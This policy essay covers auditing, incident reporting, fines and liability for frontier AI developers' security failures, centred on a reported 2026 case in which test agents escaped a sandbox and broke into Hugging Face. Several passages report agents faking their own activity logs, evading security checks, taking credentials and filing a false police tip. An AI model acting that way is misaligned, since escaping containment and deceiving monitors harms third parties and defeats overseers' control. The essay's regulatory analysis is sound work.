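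Investigators can check for more intrusions when developers keep better records. Anthropic's first review of its test runs missed a break-in, and a wider search later found it only because the transcripts still existed. A rule that developers keep tamper-evident logs for several years would therefore help auditors as well as investigators.

Another way to test an auditor is to plant something for the auditor to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's supervisor secretly changes a condition and sees whether the inspector reports it. Suppose a regulator and two of Cedar's security staff plant 20 harmless weaknesses, such as an unlisted account that can open only a decoy file. The auditor finds 12 of them, or 60%, along with 9 real weaknesses. If the real ones are equally hard to find, Cedar has about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15, and the auditor has missed about six.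 Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so six is probably too low. Even so, the regulator would have a measure of the auditor's accuracy, which is needed if auditors are to be paid for accuracy.

Compliance would still be hard to measure as precisely as in Gujarat, where the dust limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, which Illinois will ask them to judge. A specific promise, such as Cedar's limit of 20 people, leaves less room for disagreement.

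### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme provides some of the most widely quoted figures on security certification. For the basic certificate, an outside body reviews an organisation's answers to questions about five kinds of protection: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, malware protection, and prompt updates. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing of the organisation's systems.

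Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British government, cites an estimate, based on 2022 claims, that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* overview now puts the figure at 92%. The Record reported that a minister cited the 92% figure in a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working".

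Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so neither figure measures how many claims certification prevented. Suppose certification has no effect, and careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year while careless ones have a 10% chance. If 90% of certified organisations are careful, their average claim rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If only 10% of uncertified organisations are careful, their rate is 9.1%. The certified group's rate is 79% lower only because more of its members are careful.

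That example assumes extreme sorting, and the true effect is unlikely to be zero. But certified organisations are unusual. They made up 31% of Britain's large private businesses and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Many of the certified organisations surveyed also thought they would very likely have adopted the same protections without the scheme.

There is better evidence that the protections themselves work. In a 2015 test cited by Pye Tait Consulting, the protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based flaws examined, and without them none were dealt with. The test supports installing the protections, but doesn't show whether a certificate is good evidence that a company has done so.

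Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not try to measure how often certified organisations were attacked, because attacks can be rare and victims may not disclose them. Of the current and former holders, 76% had taken security measures beyond the scheme's requirements. Certification bodies sent out many of the survey links, so satisfied customers may be overrepresented. Uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security as certificate holders, which the evaluators regard as a sign of overconfidence. Among certificate holders who used the scheme to manage suppliers, 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents, 35% had not, and 57% couldn't tell.

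Insurers could produce stronger evidence from records they already hold. They could compare claims under the basic certificate with claims under Cyber Essentials Plus, among organisations of similar size and industry. Both groups chose to be certified, so the comparison would better show what independent testing adds. Insurers could also study companies that got a certificate only because a government contract required it. A contract requirement was the main reason for 35% of those surveyed, and it should depend less on how careful a company already was.

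Even a convincing result would be little evidence of whether the scheme prevents the theft of model weights. The scheme is meant to stop common attacks that use widely available tools, and it doesn't address advanced attackers who pursue a single target. If a state secretly copied the weights, that also wouldn't lead to an insurance claim.

### LiteLLM's certificates

Attackers have broken into companies that advertise certificates. LiteLLM is a software package that lets programmers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were online for about 40 minutes. They collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) confirms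 the compromise and links it to TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack in May.

The attackers appear to have got in through a security check that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process, using Trivy, a tool that scans software for flaws. Attackers had published malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM said the damage was made worse by a shared build environment, long-lived publishing credentials stored where the scanner could read them, and an unpinned version of Trivy. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because that image pinned its dependencies.

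At the time, LiteLLM's website said the company had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. A pseudonymous writer described as a former client had already accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports and using sham auditors, the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported. Delve denies issuing fake reports and says that independent, licensed auditors write the final ones. It later offered customers free repeat audits.

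The LiteLLM case shows that a customer who relied on the company's two certificates would have learned nothing about the route the attackers used. It doesn't show that the certificates were fraudulent, or that better ones would have prevented the attack. An honest auditor might also have missed the weaknesses. SOC 2 includes a criterion on managing suppliers, but an auditor could review LiteLLM's contracts and supplier list without asking whether the release process pinned the version of its scanner. A single case also can't show whether certified companies suffer fewer attacks than others.

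LiteLLM responded with both kinds of checking. According to LiteLLM (2026), its staff compared earlier releases with the public source code, an outside firm, Veria Labs, independently reviewed the last 20 versions, and neither found signs of tampering. Customers could repeat the comparison, since the files still exist. The company also hired Vanta, another compliance firm, and now has a SOC 2 Type 2 report from an independent auditor. That report covers how the company manages its controls, while the comparison addresses the narrower question of whether those versions are safe to use.

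### Repairing audits, and the price

The remedy with the best evidence is to have someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor, and to have a second party check the work. In Gujarat the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced estimated benefits of $7,300. Duflo and colleagues call these numbers far from definitive. Audit fees nearly doubled, partly because the old ones hadn't covered the cost of real measurements. If Cedar's audit fee rose in the same proportion, from $1 million to about $1.9 million, the increase would be 0.13% of its revenue. The larger drawback is that Cedar would have to show its weaknesses to a firm it didn't choose. Cedar could be allowed to object on security grounds, as long as the body that assigns auditors decides whether the objection is reasonable.

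Checklists can replace judgement, but they also catch things that looser standards miss. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the scheme's five basic protections. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company can be certified for how it manages security and still leave out ordinary measures. A short compulsory list is therefore worth keeping as a minimum. Auditors also need time to look for what the list omits, using planted weaknesses and attack tests. Four testers working for 20 days at $3,000 a day each would add $240,000 to Cedar's bill, and their findings would be harder to compare between companies than checklist results.

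Audits also go out of date. The attack on LiteLLM came five days after the attack on Trivy, so a one-day inspection at a random time of year would have had about a 1% chance of falling between them. An auditor could still have noticed the unpinned scanner and the exposed credentials on an earlier visit, because they had probably been there for longer. Continuous automated monitoring would catch more changes, but it adds another tool that needs access to the company's systems, and Trivy, itself an automated check, gave attackers a way in. A monitoring tool should therefore run on a separate machine, with permission to read settings but no access to publishing credentials or weights.

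The fourth problem is a shortage of qualified people, which is more serious for frontier AI than for basic security. Cyber Essentials grew from 500 certificates a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024, and by then had over 900 assessors. That is roughly 46 certificates per assessor a year. Assessors can work at that pace because the requirements are simple and the basic level relies on the company's own answers, but auditors of a frontier developer can't.

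If ten developers each needed eight auditors for six months a year, the audits would take the equivalent of 40 full-time people, and re-checking a fifth of their work would take eight more. At $400,000 each, the total would be about $19 million a year, which the developers could easily afford. It would be harder to find 48 people who understand both computer security and frontier models and have no financial stake in a developer, because many of those with the right experience work for one. Barring auditors from auditing a former employer for two years would protect their independence, but it would make the shortage worse at first. Government institutes could do the re-checks, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The colleges could not take on audits of the plants they re-checked, so they did not risk losing those plants as clients.

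## When incidents and flaws must be reported

Auditors visit periodically, so between visits outsiders learn of a breach only if somebody tells them. An authority that receives an incident report can look for patterns across companies or intervene. A software maker can write a fix once somebody reports the flaw, and a victim who gets a warning can change passwords and look for the intruder.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a flaw in its package server to JFrog, and two weeks later it warned Hugging Face and told the public. A spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The main reporting rules for AI developers and software makers mostly cover reporting to authorities, with little on notifying outsiders whom a developer's model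 has attacked.

### Deadlines and triggers

| Rule | What the company must report | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional corrections |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so; same 24-hour rule | Optional corrections |
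| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred; same 24-hour rule | Optional corrections |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
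| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours after becoming aware | A fuller report at 72 hours; a final one 14 days after a fix is available, or for incidents a month after the 72-hour report |

The Code's deadlines come from METR's summary. The two newer state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' reporting duty begins then, a year before its framework and audit duties.

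All three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. It can be any of the following:

- somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, in the narrow sense described earlier, materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

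A foreign state could therefore copy a developer's weights, and these laws would not require the developer to report it unless the theft led to injury or catastrophic damage and somebody traced that harm back to the stolen model. The Code requires a report within five days of a serious breach and expressly includes the theft of weights. This makes it a much better rule for protecting weights, which are the main asset security regulation is meant to protect.

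The laws' reporting periods also start at different points. Suppose staff at Cedar, the invented developer, find logs on 3 March that strongly suggest a model has deceived its monitors in the way the definition describes, and they confirm it on 17 March. The report would be due by 6 March in New York and Illinois. California's deadline would be 1 April if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, which the law leaves unclear.

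The required contents of a report differ as much as the deadlines. The Illinois General Assembly asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Under the Code, a developer must also explain the root cause, the chain of events and what it has done or recommends doing in response. Officials need these extra details to judge whether the same thing could happen at another company.

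The TanStack attack exposed OpenAI's signing certificates. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers AI developers' apps, so a repeat of that attack would now probably have to be reported within 24 hours. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists harm to a product's authenticity as an example of a severe incident.

Manufacturers file these reports by hand on a website that opened on 11 September, the day the reporting duty began. *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026), from the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, describes a flaw in the site's timer. The site sets the second deadline at 48 hours after the first report, although the law allows 72 hours from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the flaw or incident. A company that files its first report after six hours could therefore appear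 overdue to the regulator at hour 54, with 18 hours still left.

### The July breach under each rule

The dates below assume that OpenAI's reporting deadlines ran from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, JFrog, which learned of the first flaw on 6 July, would have had the duty to report.

| Rule | In force at the time? | Does the breach meet the definition? | First report due | Who would have been told |
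|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Disputed; a state official said no | 4 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Same definition, same dispute | 23 July | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Same definition, same dispute | 23 July | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, but not enforceable until 2 August | Disputed; it may depend on which model did what | 25 July | The EU's AI Office |
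| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | Unclear for an AI attacker | 7 July | A national response team and ENISA |

The Californian dispute is about the clause on deception, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the agents might have used deception, though public reports did not then show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They thought the hardest requirement to meet was that the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

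The law excludes a safety evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether models would deceive their developer. KQED therefore reads too much into the text when it gives the simpler reason that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the two groups also found agents evading automated security checks at both companies. The evidence of deception is therefore stronger than when the official spoke. The official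 may still be right because of the catastrophic-risk requirement, but a reporting duty shouldn't depend on a question that took outside experts weeks to investigate.

Whether European rules require OpenAI to report the incident depends on the part GPT-5.6 Sol played, because the rules probably don't cover the research model that took most of the actions. OpenAI says that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on a Hugging Face production machine and obtained temporary credentials from it. That alone looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI could argue that the version it tested had reduced safeguards and was never released to customers, so it remains unclear whether the incident must be reported.

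Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents had no permission to take over the package server, but they were trying to pass a test, and it's unclear whether software can be a malicious actor. There is a good practical reason to count the flaw as exploited, because a human attacker could use it the next day.

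If the Act's reporting rules had applied in July and covered the agents, JFrog would also have had to inform affected users. JFrog does not have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September, according to ENISA guidance that ComplexDiscovery quotes. If it learns today that somebody is exploiting an older flaw, it must report the exploitation.

None of the reports due after 20 July could have prevented the break-in, which had ended a week earlier. An earlier report might have helped. A law could have required developers to report any escape from a test environment within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was harmed. If the 72 hours had started with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, 11 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials couldn't have warned Hugging Face, because the agents had not yet attacked it. But somebody at OpenAI would have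 had to write an account of what the agents were doing, which the leaders who allowed the tests to restart on 7 July didn't have.

Arnold and Llerena want similar changes to the law, which would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

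### Warnings that reached victims late

None of the five rules required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. Under the state laws and the Code, reports go to governments, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to inform its own users. California's data-breach law, which KQED mentions, requires a hacked company to disclose its own breach, so it doesn't help a company that hasn't noticed the intruder.

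OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection, so a 24-hour deadline for warning victims would have changed nothing.

Other warnings took much longer. The operator of an Australian portal for Medicare statistics learned on 10 September of access in June. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. But the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. Mission Local also relays a Reuters report connecting OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

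A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident does not speed up detection. It would work better alongside a duty to check regularly where test traffic has gone. If a developer reviewed all outgoing connections every week and had to warn victims within a day of finding an intrusion, a victim would be warned at most eight days after the intrusion, as long as the review caught it. The review would also have to cover connections to ordinary websites, because submitting a false tip through a public form requires no break-in and an alarm that detects only hacking could miss it.

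The warning can be short. Hugging Face needed to know which accounts the agents had used and when, so that it could replace credentials and search its logs. It could do both before OpenAI worked out why the agents had attacked.

### A clearinghouse for flaws

Reports to software makers pose a different problem because there are too many of them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the US Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its tasks as coordinating who scans which software, finding and confirming flaws, and deciding which flaws need fixing first and how patches reach users.

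Coordination could save maintainers a lot of work. Suppose three companies scan the same library with AI models and each finds 100 flaws, including 60 that all three find and 40 that the others miss. The maintainer receives 300 reports about 180 flaws. If each report takes two hours to assess, a clearinghouse that removed the 120 duplicates would save 240 hours. It would save more by confirming flaws before passing them on, since a shortage of human reviewers slowed Project Glasswing.

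The order instructed the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse. Two days later it did not yet exist, and Morgan Lewis was advising companies to watch how the department carried out the instruction. Participation is voluntary, so a company that finds a dangerous flaw can choose not to report it. A central list of unpatched flaws would also be extremely useful to an attacker. The clearinghouse could reduce that danger by deleting the technical details once the maintainer has them and keeping only enough to recognise duplicate reports.

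The clearinghouse's effectiveness could be measured by the time between a report and users installing a patch, and by the share of reports that maintainers reject as false or already known. The number of reports it handles would be a poor measure.

### Early reports and their costs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its test runs and discover its own break-ins, which is the best evidence that reporting helps others. If OpenAI had disclosed the internet access that one of its teams saw in May, Anthropic might have searched weeks sooner.

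But a public announcement prompted the search. California exempts critical safety reports from public-records requests, and its law lets officials share them with other parts of government but does not provide for sharing them with rival developers. The state's first annual summary of incidents, with names removed, is due from January 2027. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides for a similar report from 2028. Both will come too late to help anyone stop an attack under way.

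Confidentiality is useful because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the response team that receives a report normally shares it at once with its counterparts in every EU country where the product is sold. That could be up to 27 teams, and the details might leak from any of them. The team can delay sharing in exceptional cases, and an unpatched flaw that is easy to exploit seems a good candidate. Officials could also publish a warning without describing the flaw. In July, a warning to check whether the package server on a test network could reach the internet would have been enough for other developers and told attackers very little.

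Early reports are also more likely to be false alarms. Suppose ten developers each see 40 alerts a month that might mean a model has escaped, and one in 50 is real. If they had to report every alert within 24 hours, an agency would receive 400 reports a month, eight of them real. At five hours each, reading them would take about 13 people full time. If developers had three days to investigate and could rule out nine in ten of the false alarms, the agency would get about 47 reports, which two people could handle. Three days is a reasonable limit for telling an authority, but developers should tell known victims sooner, because an intruder can do a lot of damage in that time.

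A company can avoid having anything to report by not looking, and this is the hardest problem with reporting rules to fix. Every deadline in the first table depends in some way on what the company knows. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois stops a developer from delaying a report by putting off a formal finding, but a developer that never reads its logs may never form the belief. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in reporting duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and they recommend minimum requirements for the assessments. The equivalent for incidents would be a minimum standard for keeping and reviewing logs. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies report some findings in anonymous, combined form, so that a company that searches thoroughly doesn't look worse than one that doesn't search.

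Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief notice first if a full report would interfere with stopping the incident, with the details to follow once it is over. The Cyber Resilience Act already uses staged reporting, and the state laws could do the same without requiring much more of developers in the first three days. OpenAI's own account, which contained most of what other companies needed to learn, did not appear until 26 August, more than five weeks after the company linked its agents to the breach.

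## Penalties, liability and the power to stop a company

A developer saves money by not reading its logs, unless somebody finds out and makes it pay more than it saved. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), ties each fine to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed law has the same figures. New York's fines are similar.

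Late changes to California's bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The penalty clauses in California and Illinois apply only to large developers. Birch, the invented start-up with $80 million in revenue, must report serious incidents in both states, but it cannot be fined under either clause for failing to do so.

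### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose Cedar, the larger invented developer, can save $20 million by leaving out a safeguard that the law requires. If it considers only money, it will install the safeguard when

chance of detection × penalty > cost avoided.

Cedar gains $20 million by not complying, so with a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $40 million to deter it. A $1 million fine costs Cedar $500,000 on average, and even if detection were certain, Cedar would come out $19 million ahead. California's original $10 million penalty would also have been too small.

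The total fine could grow if one omission counts as many violations. California's law doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a safeguard missing for a year might count once or 365 times. Cedar would need to commit 41 violations in California, or 15 in Illinois, before the maximum fines passed $40 million.

Smaller fines can deter violations if regulators catch more of them. If a violation gains a company $20 million and regulators catch one in ten, the fine must exceed $200 million, but if they catch nine in ten, about $22 million is enough. This is a good reason to combine fines with audits and compulsory logs. Illinois partly does this by making large developers liable for a fine if they fail to get their yearly audit.

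Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence. If Cedar would still have a 10% chance of paying the fine after installing the safeguard, compliance lowers its risk by only 40 percentage points, from 50% to 10%, and the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make compliance worthwhile. Vague duties make wrongful penalties more likely, so they undermine the regulator's aims as well as harming the company.

A small fine may still work if it makes a failure public. If customers cancelled contracts worth $45 million in profit after learning of the violation, Cedar's average loss would be $23 million, and the safeguard would be worth buying. But that depends on which failures customers care about, and they may care about their own data but not about whether a test could escape into somebody else's network.

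### A fixed sum or a share of revenue

European fines can rise with a company's size. Resilient Cyber (2026), a security newsletter that criticises the EU's technology laws, cites fines of up to 7% of global revenue. The table compares that maximum with a 1% fine and a fixed fine of $1 million. Juniper is an invented company much larger than Cedar.

| Company | Yearly revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Fine of 1% | Fine of 7% |
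|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $80 million | 1.25% | $0.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Cedar | $700 million | 0.14% | $7 million | $49 million |
| Juniper | $40 billion | 0.0025% | $400 million | $2.8 billion |

Juniper would hardly notice the fixed fine. But a fine set as a percentage of revenue may not deter a company either, because 1% of Cedar's revenue is still far below the $40 million needed to deter it. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much a company saved by skipping a safeguard. A regulator could instead set the fine by estimating the saving and dividing it by the chance of detection, but the company would have an incentive to understate the saving, and nobody would know the chance of detection very well.

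Resilient Cyber objects that percentage fines can become a way to raise money. It blames European regulation for part of a 41% gap between American and European economic output, but concedes that demographics, energy costs and fragmented markets also contributed. The gap is poor evidence about security penalties because it opened from 2014 onward, and the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties haven't begun. The worry about raising money is more reasonable, but it applies to fixed fines too. Illinois pays penalties collected under its AI law into a fund attached to the Attorney General's office, which also decides whether to sue.

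### From a letter to a lawsuit

American officials have mostly pursued the July breach under consumer-protection law, which is much older than the AI statutes. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records, warning that courts could punish it for losing them, and demanded that it not retaliate against whistleblowers.

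Alabama followed with a subpoena on 20 August, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. One is for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Another is for documents showing all damage anyone suffered. Answers to the first could show whether managers ignored warnings, and the documents could matter to a victim seeking compensation.

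The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, so what a company told its customers may matter as much as how it ran its tests. Curi's source said the agency also plans to make top executives testify.

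California moved furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (see California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that many people share. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were secure and closely monitored while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped.

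OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its strengthened safeguards. Other developers did have similar incidents, which is a good reason to investigate them too. But those incidents are a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said and knew.

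The complaint also shows that outsiders may learn little without a subpoena. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If the chance of detection were 27 in 80, the penalty in Cedar's example would have to exceed about $59 million, though not every incident is a violation. Subpoenas also have limits. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

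The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends far more on how the court counts violations than on that rate. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which is closer to the cost-avoided test than a fixed sum is.

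A company that promises little is harder to catch under a law against deception, just as it is under a law that holds companies to their published frameworks. California's nuisance claim avoids this problem because it rests on the danger to everyone with a computer connected to the internet, regardless of what OpenAI said about its tests.

### Orders to stop

An order can cost a company more than a fine. If a court stopped Cedar's tests and so delayed a model expected to earn $4 million a day in profit, ten days of delay would cost Cedar $40 million. Cedar could also end the loss by fixing the problem, whereas a fine for last year's conduct stays the same whatever the company does next.

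The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all tests that push its models towards advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. California is now asking a court for binding orders. The evidence from July supports a conditional stop of this kind, because OpenAI restarted its tests before it understood the escape. A permanent ban would be a mistake, because developers and regulators need these tests to find out what a model can do before somebody steals it or the company releases it.

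Public Citizen and other nonprofits want a much broader remedy. Claims Journal's November 2026 article *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. They too rely on California's law on unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. These warnings are relevant to whether the companies knew of the danger, but citing them in lawsuits may discourage executives from voicing them. Halting development would also go well beyond the security failures of 2026, and a judge would find it much harder to decide when frontier development was safe enough to resume than to check whether a test environment is sealed.

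From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it doesn't show whether its security is adequate. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Lawmakers could turn the filing into a real licence by making it depend on a satisfactory audit and letting the state suspend it. Companies would then need a quick way to appeal, because a wrongful suspension could do as much damage as a justified one.

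### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also punish a supplier by treating it as too dangerous to buy from. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its model Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

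A federal court in California had reached a different result in August, finding that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's November 2026 note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. Both decisions could survive, since they concern different laws and a government can have a plausible security reason for a measure and still adopt it to punish a company.

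The security reason has some merit. An army that depends on a model has to worry that the supplier will change or withdraw it at a bad moment, and a supplier that objects to some military uses may seem more likely to do so. But any developer that keeps updating its models can influence them. Anthropic differed from other developers in the terms it asked for, and the government could have dealt with those by buying from another supplier.

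When an agency uses a security power after a failed negotiation, other buyers learn little about the supplier's security. A hospital that reads of the designation can't tell whether Anthropic's systems are easy to break into. The break-ins that Claude models carried out during tests would be better evidence, and they had nothing to do with the contract dispute. An agency that uses such a power should have to name the weakness, explain what would remove it, and apply the same test to other suppliers. If the supplier can resolve the problem only by accepting the agency's contract terms, the agency is probably using the power to bargain.

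### When two companies share the blame

Fines go to the state, so a victim who wants compensation has to sue. The Illinois law creates no private right to sue, but it leaves remedies under other laws in place. The two obvious theories are negligence, which requires proof that a company failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, which makes a company pay for certain harms even if it was careful. Florida pleaded both when it sued OpenAI in June over alleged harms from ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case doesn't concern a security breach, but plaintiffs could try the same theories after an escape.

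Suppose Cedar runs a dangerous test beside a package server made by Elm, the small invented supplier. The server has a flaw that nobody knows about, and Cedar has left it connected to the internet. Agents escape through the server and do $30 million of damage to a group of hospitals. Before the test, the chance of such an escape was 10% a year, so the expected loss was $3 million a year.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of an escape afterwards | Average harm prevented |
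|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar removes the outside connection | $200,000 | 1% | $2.7 million |
| Elm reviews its code more thoroughly | $1 million | 8% | $0.6 million |

If only one company can be liable, it should be Cedar, which could have prevented more harm for less money. Making Elm pay instead would give it a reason to buy a review that costs more than it saves, and would leave Cedar free to keep the connection. But suppliers have many customers, and if ten companies ran similar tests beside Elm's server, the $1 million review would prevent $6 million of harm. A sensible rule would therefore hold Elm to the care a competent maker takes, but not make it pay for every flaw that such care would miss.

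The division of blame should change once somebody reports the flaw. If Elm then waits six months to fix it, Elm's share should grow. If Elm releases a patch in a week and Cedar doesn't install it, most of the responsibility moves back to Cedar. By this reasoning, OpenAI would bear most of the responsibility for the July breach, because JFrog had not known of the flaws and OpenAI had chosen to rely on JFrog's server for containment. Hugging Face's claim might shrink a little because of the credentials exposed on its site.

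Even a fair division of liability can leave the victim without full compensation. If a court assigned 20% of the hospitals' loss to Elm, Elm would owe $6 million, more than its annual revenue. Lawmakers could let the hospitals collect the whole sum from Cedar, which would then have to recover Elm's share. Cedar, which chose Elm, would then bear the risk of Elm's bankruptcy and would probably start asking whether its suppliers carry insurance. A volunteer who wrote a library inside the server should owe nothing, for the same reasons that the Cyber Resilience Act exempts volunteers.

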